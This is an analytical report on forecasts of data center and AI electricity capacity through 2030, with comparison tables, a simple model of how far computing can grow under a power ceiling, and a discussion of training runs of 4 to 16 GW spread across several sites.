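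Such comparisons tend to overstate the limit because they leave out some of the generation customers build for themselves and the spare capacity outside peak hours. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to power 15 to 27 GW of data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. It also finds that a reliable on-site plant has to be 30% to 70% larger than the load it serves, which uses more of the scarce turbines. Only about a fifth of these US projects had started clearing land or building when the IEA checked them by satellite.

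### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Date | Covers | Capacity in 2030 (GW) | Average use in 2030 (GW) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, *World Energy Outlook 2026* | 2026 | World, all data centers | 240 | 114 | Scenario that allows for bottlenecks |
| Gartner | June 2026 | World, all | 290 | Over 137 | Market model |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | World, AI | Over 100 | | Trends |
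| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | US, AI | Over 50 | | Trends |
| CSIS, fastest scenario | Early 2025 | US, generative AI | 84 | | Spending trend |
| BloombergNEF, main forecast | July 2026 | US, all | 118 | | Projects |
| BloombergNEF, second forecast | July 2026 | US, all | 160 | | Chip deliveries |
| S&P Global | October 2025 | US, except companies' in-house sites | 134 | 83 | Market model |
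| EPRI | February 2026 | US, all | | 43–90 | Projects |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | US, except cryptocurrency mining | | 74 (59–96) | Chip shipments |

Converting these figures to worldwide AI capacity takes a few more assumptions. The IEA's 90 GW of new AI capacity, added to today's 45 GW, makes about 135 GW. Nearly half of the US capacity that BloombergNEF projects is for AI, and the United States will host 64% of the world's AI chips by power demand in 2033, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). Half of BloombergNEF's 118 GW, divided by 64%, is about 90 GW. CSIS's 84 GW becomes 130 to 170 GW if the United States has 50% to 64% of the world total.

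Gartner's forecast implies the most AI capacity. Gartner (2025) expected AI servers to use 44% of data centers' electricity in 2030, not counting their cooling. Applying that share to 290 GW gives about 130 GW. Including cooling, the figure is about 195 GW if AI's share of cooling electricity matches its share of server electricity.

Sites under construction already account for much of this growth. The IEA tracks 93 large AI data centers with 17 GW running out of 50 GW planned, Asianet Newsable reported. Finishing all of them would add 33 GW and bring the world total to about 78 GW. Reaching 135 GW would take another 57 GW from smaller sites and from campuses that haven't broken ground, most of which would need to start by about 2028.

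Expected investment doesn't rule out 90 GW by 2030. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, that would cost $2.7 trillion, and the IEA expects $4 trillion of investment by 2030 in data centers of all kinds and the energy equipment for them.

### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts of computers' electricity use have often been much too high. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that half of the US electric grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. More than 25 years later, data centers use about 5% of US electricity. Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times the real figure. Forecasters who multiply the number of AI chips by their rated power also risk overestimating electricity use, though by less.

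The IEA once projected that data centers could use 1,050 TWh in 2026, according to the insurance broker Gallagher. That was the top of a range that also included cryptocurrency mining. Gartner now expects data centers to use 565 TWh in 2026.

Recent forecasts have more often been too low. BloombergNEF found that the United States had over 47 GW of data centers at the end of 2025, 16% more than it had forecast. In Texas it had expected 7.4 GW and found 8.9 GW. Most forecasters have since raised their 2030 figures, some by a lot:

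| Forecast for 2030 | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, US capacity | 78 GW (December 2025) | 118 GW (July 2026) | +52% |
| S&P Global, US capacity | 134 GW (October 2025) | Over 180 GW (2026) | At least +34% |
| Gartner, world electricity use | 980 TWh (November 2025) | Over 1,200 TWh (June 2026) | At least +22% |
| IEA, world electricity use | 945 TWh (April 2025) | 1,000 TWh (2026) | +6% |

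EPRI's US estimates also rose by about 60% between 2024 and February 2026. BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 has risen even more. According to the American Public Power Association, it was 106 GW in December 2025, 36% higher than seven months earlier. By July 2026 it was 194 GW.

BloombergNEF says the biggest reason for its latest increase is that the project pipeline grew by 101 GW in about seven months. A forecast based on announcements rises whenever companies announce more, even if several developers are competing for the same customer. The IEA's figure has barely moved, probably because the agency assumes that shortages of chips, memory and power equipment will limit growth whatever companies announce. It says these bottlenecks "moderate our outlook". Its projection for 2025 was also about right, with growth of 17%.

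Chip counts also need correcting. Smith and colleagues lowered their estimates for 2023 and 2024 because companies had received fewer GPUs than earlier data showed. Their estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, is at the low end of the range the laboratory published that December.

Forecasts have tended to be too low over one or two years and, on the older record, too high over ten. A forecast for 2030 made in 2026 looks four years ahead, which falls between those two spans. Equipment orders and construction make a doubling of AI capacity a fairly safe prediction, but a quadrupling depends on projects that haven't started.

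### Does US demand outstrip supply by ten times?

US data centers cannot literally be demanding ten times as much power as is currently supplied, because nine out of ten would then have no electricity. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* makes this claim in reporting on a study by the insurance broker Howden. The headline may come from comparing the wrong numbers.

Howden found that data centers' demand has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and the grid by 2% a year, so demand has grown about ten times as fast. According to the same article, data centers made up 5% of the grid in 2025, so the total supply is about 20 times what they use.

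The difference in growth rates is still a problem, though a smaller one. If data centers use 5% of the electricity supply and their use grows by 19% a year, they need an extra 0.95% of total supply over the next year. Supply grows by 2% a year, so data centers take about half of the increase. At these rates, their share would double to about 10.5% around 2030, and from then on their growth alone would use up everything the grid adds.

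The 19% is a 25-year average that depends heavily on the starting share of 0.1% in 2000. Berkeley Lab found that US data centers' electricity use rose from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023, or 13% a year. Growth has since sped up.

### How fast computing grows under a power ceiling

A simple model shows what these forecasts mean for computing. Suppose AI capacity grows steadily from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to a ceiling of *C* gigawatts at the end of 2030, and each megawatt delivers *e* times as much computing every year:

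$$\text{yearly growth in computing} = \left(\frac{C}{30}\right)^{1/5} \times e$$

With a ceiling of 100 GW, power grows by 27% a year. If efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year, computing capacity grows about 1.8-fold a year (1.27 × 1.4), or 18-fold over five years. Recent growth has been much faster. Epoch AI's estimates range from 2.5-fold a year for the computing power of newly sold chips to 3.4-fold for the world's whole stock. At 2.5-fold a year, computing capacity would grow 98-fold in five years.

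The table varies both assumptions. EPRI's paper gives 1.26 as the long-run efficiency trend for a broad set of GPUs and 1.52 as a high case in which developers also switch to less precise arithmetic.

| Ceiling in 2030 | Growth in power per year | Computing, *e* = 1.26 | Computing, *e* = 1.4 | Computing, *e* = 1.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 GW | 15% | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 100 GW | 27% | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.9-fold |
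| 135 GW | 35% | 1.7-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 200 GW | 46% | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 300 GW | 58% | 2.0-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.4-fold |

No combination reaches 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing capacity. If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, that rate would require about 545 GW of AI data centers worldwide by the end of 2030. Growth of 3.4-fold a year would require about 2,500 GW, nearly twice the capacity of all US power plants. Doubling the power ceiling from 100 to 200 GW raises yearly growth only from 1.8-fold to 2.0-fold, because the extra power is spread over five years of compound growth.

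The slowdown would also come late, because the world already has about 45 GW, more than the 38 GW that the path to 100 GW includes for the end of 2026. The 45 GW estimate could be off by half. Growing from 45 GW to 100 GW by the end of 2030 would take only 22% a year, down from about 50% in 2026. If the 2026 pace continued, capacity would reach about 230 GW.

The model assumes, somewhat optimistically, that the average chip's efficiency improves as fast as the newest chip's. This happens only if owners keep replacing old chips. If the average chip in 2025 was three quarters as efficient as the newest, and owners add new chips but never retire any, computing capacity under the 100 GW ceiling grows about 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.8-fold. Owners short of power will replace some old chips, so the real figure probably lies between the two.

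In another respect, the model is too pessimistic. It measures raw computing, but the capacity to serve AI agents has recently grown much faster per megawatt. A power ceiling would therefore slow the growth of AI services less than the growth of raw computing.

### Training runs of 4 to 16 GW

Training one leading model takes a lot of power for months. The biggest training runs of early 2025, for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, used a site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW, about seven times the power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest run will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same range for 2030.

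They calculated the growth in power from three other trends:

$$\text{growth in power} = \frac{\text{growth in training computing}}{\text{growth in duration} \times \text{growth in efficiency}}$$

The computing used to train a leading model has grown about 4-fold a year, while training runs have become 26% longer and chips 40% more efficient each year. Dividing 4 by 1.26 and 1.4 gives about 2.3, close to the observed 2.2-fold annual growth in training power. Through 2030, EPRI and Epoch AI assume that computing will keep growing 4.2-fold a year and efficiency will improve by 33% to 52% a year. They expect training runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, because many already last about 100 days. Their central estimate is that training power will grow 2.6-fold a year, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9.

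The forecast assumes that a lab that can't make its training runs longer will build larger clusters to keep computing on trend. This is doubtful because the lab could instead accept slower growth in computing, and its power use would then grow more slowly too. The forecast also leaves out limits on the power supply. Epoch AI says it is not certain that so much growth is feasible, especially at the upper end.

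A 100 GW ceiling would leave room for the low end of the range. The largest training run in 2025 used about 0.5% of the world's AI capacity, so the biggest runs can keep growing for years by taking a larger share. A 4 GW run would use 4% of 100 GW, and a 16 GW run would use 16%.

Whether a single lab could power a 16 GW training run depends on how concentrated the industry becomes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. At 30% of 100 GW, they would average 10 GW each for training, experiments and customers, which is too little for a 16 GW run. Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's computing by 2028. Each might then have 25 GW or more, but a 16 GW run would still leave little for customers, whose payments have to finance the run.

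Once the largest training run can't take a larger share of total power, its computing has to grow more slowly. With total power growing 27% a year, efficiency 40% and run duration 15%, training computing would grow about 2-fold a year, half the historical rate.

A lab can reduce the power it needs by training for longer. Under EPRI and Epoch AI's assumptions, runs would last about 200 days by 2030. Stretching a run to 14 months would cut its power by more than half, lowering the range from 4 to 16 GW to about 2 to 7.5 GW. According to research that EPRI cites, if a run lasts longer than 14 or 15 months, a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time with a better model. Labs have usually kept their runs far shorter because rivals release new models every few months.

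### Spreading a run over several sites

The largest planned campus, Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 2.7 GW of facility power in 2028. If the capacity of the largest planned campus kept doubling every 20 months, it would reach about 5 GW of IT power by the end of 2030. A single campus might therefore be able to power a 4 GW training run, but a 10 GW run would almost certainly need several campuses.

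During training, chips work on different batches of data and must regularly combine their results into one shared set of model parameters. If the chips are in different cities, slow or overloaded links between them leave expensive chips idle. According to EPRI's paper, the delay over long distances is small enough in principle for sites thousands of miles apart to train a model together, but the sites need a lot of new fiber-optic cable. Google has already trained its Gemini models across data centers in several metropolitan areas, and it has reportedly built linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart.

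Two linked sites 30 miles apart can use different substations, which helps when one local line is full. But they probably still depend on the same utility and regional power plants, so a shortage of generation would affect both. A lab that wants to get around a regional shortage like PJM's has to link sites hundreds of miles apart.

In a 2025 study, Epoch AI worked out how a 10 GW training run could be split across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. Each site would need about 0.8 GW, which several existing campuses can supply. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses before they split runs this way, since a single campus avoids the extra cables and coordination. Anthropic seemed to expect the change sooner, predicting in 2025 that by 2027 the leading training runs would need linked clusters drawing 5 GW in total, about four times the IT power of the largest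 single site in December 2026.

Spreading a training run across sites makes it easier to find the power but doesn't reduce the amount needed, and the chips cost the same wherever they are. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, the data centers for a 10 GW run would cost about $300 billion, so a lab would need to use them for much more than one model.
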